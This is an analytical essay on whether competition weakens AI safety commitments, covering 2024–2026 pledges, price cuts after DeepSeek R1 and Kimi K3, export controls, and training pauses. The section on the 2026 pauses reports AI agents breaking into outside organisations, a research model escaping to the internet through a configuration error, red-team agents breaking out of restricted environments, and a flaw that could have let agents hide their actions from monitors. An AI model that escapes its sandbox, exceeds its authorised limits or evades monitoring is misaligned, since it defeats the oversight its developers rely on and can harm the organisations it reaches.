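In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. Western companies have made many similar promises. But the signatories did not promise to set thresholds at which they would stop, so this pledge alone does not give Western companies strong evidence of their rivals' safeguards.

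Six leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Amodei credits it with encouraging something close to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. It has no legal force, and Scripps News describes it as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. All six are American, so the accord could reduce the pressure they put on each other but does not restrain foreign developers behind them.

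The European Union's voluntary code of practice has a wider reach because the law behind it applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Mistral committed to it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

The code does allow less testing when a developer's new model is at least as safe as a comparable reference model already on the market. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable, so a rival's dangerous release would not qualify. A competitor clause, by contrast, can excuse a developer for adding to a level of risk that has not been judged acceptable.

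California's SB 53 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Anthropic meets such requirements in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic's more ambitious commitments have less legal force.

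### Whether competition was the real reason

The texts prove that companies regard competition as a legitimate reason to relax their safeguards or not to delay a model, but they can't prove that competition caused any particular change. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic attributed its February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy to the speed of AI development and the lack of federal agreement on regulation. The company had hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies and that laws would follow, but this had only partly happened. It also said that lists of specific safeguards for future models had proved too rigid, a reason unrelated to rivals.

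Politics may also have influenced version 3.0. On the day Anthropic published it, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until the end of the week to relax restrictions on the military use of Claude. Those restrictions are in a different policy, and nothing in the texts connects the two events. But Anthropic could have written the same appendix because of commercial and political pressure or because it sincerely doubted the value of pausing alone.

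Anthropic's other statements don't settle the question either. According to Calvin, Anthropic said after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei is more moderate in his November essay. He thinks a company that is behind can still raise the industry's standards, though less powerfully, and acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

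### Whether a conditional pledge is more honest

Even some critics of the new policy defend Anthropic's openness about it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thinks the company has basically given up hard commitments, but that breaking them officially is more honest than breaking them silently later, and much better than rewriting the policy just before a release. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone, governments and the public are better off knowing it, because they can stop counting on a safeguard that doesn't exist and regulators have a stronger reason to act.

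The reply is that people relied on the earlier promise. The policy's summary described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards, and few readers would have taken this to mean "unless our competitors do". Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it. An unconditional promise can also be useful even if the company might break it, because breaking it attracts attention, as when the February rewrite made headlines. But a company that uses an exception it wrote years earlier can truthfully say it followed its policy.

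A promise to be careful unless someone else is careless gives rivals little reason to improve. A promise to match any rival that contains the risk is more useful, because it assures rivals that Anthropic won't take advantage of their caution. However, if two companies promise to match each other, both can keep their word indefinitely while doing nothing, each waiting for the other to go first. They would also need to see each other's safeguards, which they now mostly can't. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove that their models are safe, and whether the proof is good enough.

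## How companies acted when rival models appeared

Safety frameworks set out what companies may do if a rival catches up. Their actual behavior is easier to see around two releases that alarmed American companies, DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Each release can serve as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and observers compare conditions before and after. If pressure from followers weakens safety in the way the leaders claim, each release should have led to lower prices, earlier launches and shorter tests. The comparison is rough because AI companies change prices and launch models so often that any one change nearly always has another possible cause.

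### After DeepSeek R1

A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Leading companies rarely admit so openly that a company behind them has changed their schedule. But OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, is poor evidence that OpenAI sped up its releases, because it came out on 31 January and OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch it around the end of January.

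In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, down from months for earlier ones, and linked this to competition. This is what we would expect if the leaders' argument were right. However, the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI was also competing with Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, so R1 may not have been the reason.

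Prices are also hard to interpret, because they were already falling fast before R1. *Prices Tumble*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 at $5 per million input tokens, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo, and was charging $2.50 by August. DeepSeek had started a price war in China that May with a model that soon cost $0.14 per million. Any cuts after R1 continued a trend that was at least eight months old.

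### Switches between open and closed models

R1 had a clearer effect on what companies published. The chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company, had argued for closed models, but in June 2025 Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, which summarises a Stanford analysis, attributes the reversal to pressure from successful open models. In August OpenAI published open-weight models for the first time in almost six years. The Stanford analysis describes this as a direct response to Chinese competition, though the US government had endorsed open models a month earlier, which also gave OpenAI a political reason to publish.

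The researchers also think that DeepSeek and the Chinese companies that followed it probably made Americans more willing to accept the risks of open weights. If so, followers changed how much risk a leading company would take. But OpenAI did its worst-case study before it released gpt-oss, which was about eight months behind its own best model. Competition seems to have changed what OpenAI released without stopping it from testing.

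Meta was once the main American publisher of open weights, but in September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads there in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September, 63% of new fine-tuned models were built on Chinese models.

By July 2026, support for open weights had spread among companies that mostly sell closed models. Meta signed the industry letter supporting open weights, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, while Anthropic did not. Signing a letter is easy, so it is weaker evidence of support than releasing a model's weights.

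Companies also move toward closed weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max with closed weights on 16 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The model by Mladenovic and colleagues would predict this, because a developer gives away more by publishing as its model gets stronger. If other Chinese companies also withhold their weights as they approach the frontier, the best downloadable models could fall further behind it.

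### Kimi K3 and the price cuts of 2026

Moonshot first sold access to Kimi K3 through its own service, then published the weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). By Moonshot's own account, K3 was behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat both on several tests. The Nasdaq fell about 1%, according to The Week's *Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese AI model spooking Silicon Valley*.

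American companies then made large price cuts. Most of the cuts in the table below are listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Luna is the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, Terra is the mid-range version and Sol is the most powerful.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Dollars per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Anthropic launches Sonnet 5 at a temporary discount | 2 / 10 |
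| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 | 3 / 15 |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Opus 5 | 5 / 25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts Luna by 80% and Terra by 20% | Luna 0.20 / 1.20; Terra 2 / 12 |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes the Sonnet 5 discount permanent | 2 / 10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts Sol for three months | 4 / 20 (was 5 / 30) |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol 2 / 10; Opus 5.5 4 / 20 |
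| 9 November | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 | 8 / 40 (Fable 5.1 was 10 / 50) |
| 17 November | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 / 40 (GPT-6 Astra was 10 / 50) |

K3 did not start OpenAI's price cuts, though it may have affected their size or timing. OpenAI was considering cuts before K3 became public, and Semafor relayed a report to that effect about a month earlier. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reports that on 14 July, two days before K3, Altman wrote that OpenAI would be happy to charge a quarter of Fable 5's price.

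OpenAI attributes the 80% price cut to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol helped rewrite the software it runs on, which reduced the cost of serving it by 20%, and ran experiments that made its token generation over 15% more efficient. Together these would cut costs by about 30% (0.8 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.7). OpenAI mentions other improvements without giving figures, so efficiency could explain more than that, but it may well not explain the full 80%.

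The pattern of OpenAI's July price cuts suggests that Chinese open-weight models influenced them. By far the largest cut was to Luna, which competes with cheap models such as DeepSeek's. OpenAI made a small cut to Terra and none to Sol, which had no open-weight equal. Woolf points out that at its old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. In September, OpenAI's finance chief described Luna as cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026).

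Higher up the range, the American companies seem to have been responding mainly to each other. Woolf calls the sequence a tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, which both launched cheaper models on 22 September. An analyst quoted by Fortune thought Anthropic's ability to charge more was "wearing down" as OpenAI won customers on price. Even Fable became much cheaper to use in September, although its headline price stayed the same. Anthropic cut the charge for rereading earlier parts of a conversation by 75%. Coding agents do this constantly, so Woolf estimates that the total cost of using Fable for coding fell by 70–75%.

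K3's effect on release dates is harder to find. Opus 5 came out eight days after K3, far too soon for Anthropic to have built it in response, though Anthropic could have brought the launch forward. Outsiders also can't easily see how long a company tests a model before launch. The most visible change in safety work that summer was an increase at OpenAI and Anthropic, after accidents of their own.

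### What customers pay and use

A price per token can mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job. Hindustan Times reports that in a set of tests run by Artificial Analysis in July 2026, the average task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with K3 and $2.75 with Fable. Fable cost about three times as much as K3 and nearly 70 times as much as DeepSeek's model.

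K3's advantage over its nearest American equivalent did not last long. Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Opus 5 could match K3's results at about the same cost per task if customers set it to medium effort. DeepSeek kept more of its advantage. After the 80% price cut, Luna at its highest setting performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash but still cost almost twice as much per task.

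Many developers have switched to Chinese models, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. For 5 to 11 October 2026, the Chinese lead there looks larger in tokens than in requests. Chinese companies had 48% of requests, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had 40.3%, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* gives 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. These add up to much less than the week's total of 172 trillion, so they probably cover only the most popular models.

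*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that Chinese models lead in tokens but American models lead in spending. Semafor put the price of a Fable token at roughly 50 times that of a DeepSeek V4 token, so Anthropic could take in as much money as DeepSeek while processing about one-fiftieth as many tokens.

OpenRouter is also only a small part of the market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) notes that OpenAI has never ranked first on OpenRouter, probably because most of its customers buy from it directly. People who have chosen one supplier have little need for a marketplace, so OpenRouter's customers are likely to be unusually willing to switch.

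K3 did not cause the switch to Chinese models. JDN's daily figures show them taking a lasting lead around 19 March 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that by 22 November they had led the weekly rankings for 30 consecutive weeks, which puts the start in early May. DeepSeek released V4 in late April, and in June the use of Chinese models tripled while the use of American ones rose by two-thirds. The US government may have contributed. Hindustan Times reports that when the government made Fable unavailable for three weeks, many companies tried open-weight models to depend less on one supplier.

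By early August, K3 ranked first on Hugging Face with 968,000 downloads, according to *Chinese AI models sweep top five spots in global usage ranking* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use K3, because very few people have the hardware to run it, but a cloud company can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

### Why many hosts make a model cheap

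When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company may be able to sell access to the same model. Suppose an efficient host spends 15 cents to process a million tokens. If the developer charges 28 cents, one host can offer the identical model for 25 and another for 20. Customers have little reason to pay more for the same model, so the price keeps falling until it is only slightly above 15 cents. The hosts can afford this because they didn't pay to train the model.

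In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18. A developer keeps some advantage over outside hosts if customers trust it more or the hosts run short of chips. DeepSeek raised its prices considerably in mid-August and still led the OpenRouter ranking in October.

Publishing a model's weights can still make sense for a developer that can't serve every customer itself. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could use their own chips to serve the customers Moonshot was turning away.

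As in Taylor's economic model, a closed developer whose model is no better than a free one has to charge little more than the cost of computing. OpenAI and Anthropic can still make money at that price if they run their models more cheaply than the companies hosting open-weight models do, so OpenAI's work on efficiency may have been a response to open weights.

### Whether lower prices slow the frontier

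Lower prices reduce revenue only if customers don't buy enough extra tokens to make up the difference. After an 80% cut, OpenAI needs to sell five times as many Luna tokens to take in the same amount. Demand for AI has been growing very quickly. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that passes customers' requests on to many AI models. By October 2026, the average cost per token on Vercel had fallen to 43% of its April level, yet total spending had risen. Customers must therefore have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens. The data do not show how much of the money went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

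If revenue fell, a frontier company would have less to spend on training, and investors would become more cautious. According to Realtid, they already want proof that their enormous investments can be profitable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

But falling prices also give a company a reason to hurry, as the commenters on Taylor's post argued. Customers pay most for the newest models, and in November OpenAI charged four times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6.2 Sol.

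Price competition can speed up frontier development or slow it, and which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the company can borrow. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note by investment analysts, claims that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving the models and that private lenders cover the difference. As long as they do, price competition is more likely to speed up frontier development than to slow it. If lenders stopped, low prices could force companies to train fewer large models. There is no sign of that yet. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched new flagship models within ten days in November, though they may well have done so without a price war.

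### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, with rivals only months behind, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models, and Anthropic stopped some of its own training and testing. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that competition keeps leading companies from slowing down.

| Company | What it stopped | Cause | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | After two weeks |
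| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests, and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests | After several weeks, for the training |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model got onto the internet around 20 September | 1 October, after 11 days |
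| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

When OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, it said that its monitoring and security standards had to stay ahead of the risks and that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". During the two-week pause, it strengthened its test environments and monitoring and continued smaller training runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date for the largest run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes that company's measures. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) covers the news about GPT-6.1 Astra.

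The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before it resumed training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route the agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

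Even so, 11 days may not have been long enough. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several weaknesses in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company would have taken longer if its rivals had been further behind.

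OpenAI also kept selling new models while its training was paused. It launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, the day after news that it had shelved the successor to its flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price, and Woolf, who tried it, agreed that the two were comparable.

Each pause followed a failure the company had already seen in its own models. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it had legal and commercial reasons to stop as well as a concern for safety. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks after an accident despite close competition, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for six months because of a danger it only predicts.

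### Whether the leaders lost ground

OpenAI's two pauses in training add up to 25 days. If it had made no progress in that time, it would have lost about an eighth of a seven-month lead. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, 25 days of progress equals about one point, which is too little to detect given the uncertainty in each model's score. The actual loss was probably smaller, because much of OpenAI's research continued.

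The American lead did not visibly shrink after the pauses, and by November it looked more likely to grow. On OpenRouter, the use of American models rose in the week to 22 November, while the use of Chinese models fell by 6.7%. The pauses may have narrowed the lead while the new obstacles to distillation and chip rental widened it by more. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra between two and seven weeks after the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out.

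Followers showed little sign of slowing down either. NDTV cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that found ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, compared with 10 to 12 from the major American companies. But the number of launches does not measure how good the models are, and the Chinese companies would have done most of the work on them before the pauses began. They also still had several months of American progress to learn from.

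The pauses were too short to show how much followers depend on leaders. During a complete 25-day stop, a follower that needed nothing from the leader would gain 25 days, and one that got half its progress from the leader would gain about 12. Nobody can measure the lag accurately enough to tell these apart. A six-month stop would produce a three-month difference, which benchmarks could probably detect. Anthropic's November pause might provide a better test, but only if it lasts much longer than the earlier ones and OpenAI holds back too.

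## How governments acted, and what people believe about the race

American companies responded to Kimi K3 mainly by lowering prices. Officials in Washington disagreed about whether to respond by regulating American companies less or restricting Chinese models more.

### Washington after Kimi K3

The day after Moonshot launched K3, David Sacks called it a warning against regulating AI. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained about bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and wrote that this was "how you lose the AI race". The White House had been considering government reviews of new models since at least May, according to Arab News' *White House considers government reviews for AI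 models, NYT reports* (2026). In June Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue.

K3 does little to support Sacks's argument. Approval before release was only a proposal when Moonshot trained the model, so it can't have helped Moonshot catch up. Sacks had also reached his conclusion before K3 came out. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June, after the government interfered with two American releases, he warned that the country was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". He is right that American rules would not stop Moonshot from publishing its weights. Reviews that took many months could also use up much of the American lead, though a few weeks would use up very little of it.

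Other officials wanted to act against the Chinese models themselves. They had tried before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access to them without a licence.
- It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
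- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Two security agencies considered publishing a warning that would have discouraged companies from using the models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. After K3, the president's chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said publicly that sanctions were "on the table".

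The officials' public complaint was about distillation. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which Moonshot denied. Moonshot's K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, and Fable was unavailable for about three weeks in between, so copying it could have affected only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot could have learned more from older Claude models, which Anthropic had accused it of distilling in February. The complaint predates K3: The East is Read's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* cites a 24 April cable in which the State Department told American diplomats to raise Chinese distillation with foreign governments.

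### The open letter and Anthropic's reply

The talk of a ban alarmed companies that use or host open models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (Thorbecke) describes a letter in which 179 startups and founders asked the government not to ban foreign models. Larger companies followed days later, on 24 July, with their letter supporting open weights, which had 235 corporate signatories by early August, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

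In their letter, which Nvidia signed and promoted, the larger companies ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to base protections on demonstrated harms. That standard is demanding for open weights, which nobody can recall if a harm is demonstrated after release. The companies also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, but accept that unlawful copying of closed models calls for targeted legal remedies. Their position is therefore closer to the government's complaint about Moonshot than the dispute suggested, though the two sides might disagree about which copying is unlawful.

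Anthropic did not sign, and replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using them would achieve little, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers, and would do nothing about a model that China trained in secret for its army. Greg Brockman of OpenAI also opposed a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

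The New York Times nevertheless reported that both companies had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This doesn't necessarily contradict their statements, since Anthropic openly supports stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, which would restrict Chinese rivals without banning their models. More seriously, an anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The phrase "or their allies" could include people the companies did not send.

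### What Washington did instead of a ban

The administration backed away from a ban after the protests. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Instead of a general ban, the US had restrictions on government purchases, American companies' own defences against distillation, and support for American open models.

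Trump did not accept the case for slowing American companies either. In September 2026, the month Amodei called for pacing, CBS News reported that Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

New US rules on remote access to American chips took effect on 19 November 2026. They cover overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) calls them the latest step to limit China's ability to train its best models. Some operators that already rent to Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

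The rules could leave Chinese models noticeably further behind the frontier. People familiar with the companies told Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times) that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because of defences against distillation, and could slip into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. With a year between releases, its best model would be on average three months older than before, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that obstacles to distillation mainly affect the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on remote computing affect the large training runs that flagships need.

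K3 became an argument both for looser rules at home and for tighter controls on China. The White House could do both, because controls on China are compatible with letting American companies go as fast as they like. If the American lead grows as a result, these companies will have more room to slow down, but the November rules don't require them to.

### Restricted access to American models

The US government also restricted the strongest American models in 2026, which may have pushed other countries to build their own or download open-weight ones. If so, security restrictions help create the rivals that opponents of safety rules later cite.

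Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. It gave access to organisations it trusted to use the model for defence. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) credits the model with finding more than 10,000 weaknesses in networks believed to be highly secure.

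The government imposed the second restriction in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Anthropic suspended access to both models. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI then released in stages. By the end of June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that work with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos 5 was available again to a limited group, according to Axios.

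The June order gave foreign governments a better reason to worry than Anthropic's own restriction did. Under Anthropic's restriction, a French hospital could hope to qualify as a trusted defender, but the order excluded it because it was foreign. The order prompted the "kill switch" alarm that Stanford's memo recorded, and many companies tried open-weight models while Fable was unavailable.

There is much less evidence that the restrictions led governments to start national AI programmes. The number of these programmes was already growing before either restriction. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose between April and August 2026, but governments usually plan such projects long before they announce them. Official statements add little evidence, because governments already wanted to avoid depending on foreign companies, and the June order would only have strengthened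 that wish.

China's president, Xi Jinping, made the clearest official appeal to countries with that concern. He said in Shanghai on 17 July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he also promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. His speech is evidence that Beijing saw an opportunity, but no one can say the appeal worked until other governments sign contracts or adopt Chinese models.

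Governments that depend on Chinese AI face a similar risk of losing access. In October, Beijing proposed its own export controls on advanced models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) warned that Indian businesses using models from DeepSeek and Alibaba could face uncertainty over future releases.

The June order also can't explain Moonshot's K3, the rival that Washington worried about most. K3 came out about a month after the order, and Moonshot could hardly have planned and trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in that time. The other national programmes that the order might encourage are too far behind to threaten an American company's lead.

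The theory is more convincing for chips. A Harvard Kennedy School commentary argues that American export controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China by convincing companies that they had to build their own stack or lose. The November rules seem to be having a similar effect. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, according to The Business Times, while Zhipu and DeepSeek are already building systems with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

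Chip controls may therefore widen the American lead for a few years but weaken American leverage over China afterward. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how the United States uses the extra time. If it keeps developing AI as fast as it can, it will have given up some leverage without becoming any safer.

### Beijing and open weights

Xi urged listeners to encourage open source in his Shanghai speech, the day after K3 came out. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He disagrees with observers who took the speech as a decision to keep publishing powerful models whatever the risk. The first of Xi's four points was about openness, but in the second he called for greater awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for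 better measures against loss of control. Webster adds that the phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, before large language models existed.

Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 acceptable. Open releases bring China goodwill, cloud customers and a way to undercut expensive American models. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the best models need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity and the state already monitors anyone who tries to reach a large audience online. He thinks a model as good at hacking as Mythos is more likely to make Beijing restrict releases, since criminals could use it against Chinese systems. But China already considers itself very vulnerable to American hackers, so one more capable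 model might not alarm it much. A demonstration that AI can help design a pathogen might alarm officials more, but they could respond by requiring developers to filter training data instead of forbidding open release.

China's lag of about half a year behind the US may make Beijing more relaxed about AI's dangers. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI produces some unexpected danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. Chinese officials may therefore believe they'll have time to block a dangerous release. If China caught up, Beijing would lose this early warning and might become more cautious. American leaders cite the same gap as a reason not to slow down.

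ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers three scenarios in which a Chinese company builds a model comparable to Mythos. Beijing could let the company publish the model, copy the limited release that Anthropic used in Project Glasswing, or nationalise AI development.

Beijing took a step toward having a mechanism for such decisions on 16 October 2026, when it published its draft export controls. The draft covers 23 AI technologies. It would prohibit the export of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). A large model's weights and core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

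| Condition | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training used at least 10²⁶ operations | None (the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵) |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
| In the world's top ten on a recognised measure | Unclear, because rankings and measures vary |

The figures for the first two conditions come from Epoch AI, as reported by ChinaTalk. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, an American model released in 2025, is five times the first threshold. A company could avoid meeting the second condition by building a slightly smaller model. The third condition could cover far more models than the others because it includes measures as varied as safety, training efficiency and usage.

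The draft would do little to stop open releases for now because of its exemptions for open-source technology. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. ChinaTalk points out that companies even have a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final. But exporters must already register exports in advance, so Beijing is collecting information it could use to write stricter rules.

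It's also uncertain how much the draft has to do with safety. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the draft would help keep AI under human control and prevent misuse, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The controls do cover tools that write malicious code, but ChinaTalk thinks the part about frontier models is mainly meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. Either aim could lead to the same licence requirement, but a government concerned only with commercial secrets might approve the release of a dangerous model by a developer who wanted to give it away.

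None of these measures limits how fast Chinese companies develop models. Beijing has warned about loss of control and agreed to a dialogue on AI with Washington, but the warning does not amount to a response to American calls for pacing, which by late July included a letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier companies. Goldstein thinks that a global pause is impossible without China and that Beijing has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage. Even if that is its motive, Beijing might accept an agreement that limited both countries, since it would gain from an American slowdown.

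### Beliefs about Chinese advantages

Many people in American AI policy assume that China would never accept such an agreement. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, the host describes conversations at a Berkeley conference, including some with technical staff at frontier companies, that started from the premise that China will never slow down or doesn't care about AI safety. China's behaviour so far can't settle whether it would ever slow down, because a country that is behind has little reason to do so on its own, even if it would in return for American restraint.

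Qian, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, lists six advantages that people arguing against slowing down attribute to China. They say that talent, electricity and data will help China catch up at the frontier, and that commercialisation, open-weight usage and the spread of AI through the economy will let it win even if it stays behind there. She argues that they often mistake government ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities. Her evidence on electricity and data is worth testing because China could keep both advantages for a long time.

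China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian counters that China has less per person, that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and that China lacks the chips to use more power for computing. The first two points are weak, because a data centre needs a large supply in one place, whatever the national average, and a determined government could give data centres priority over factories.

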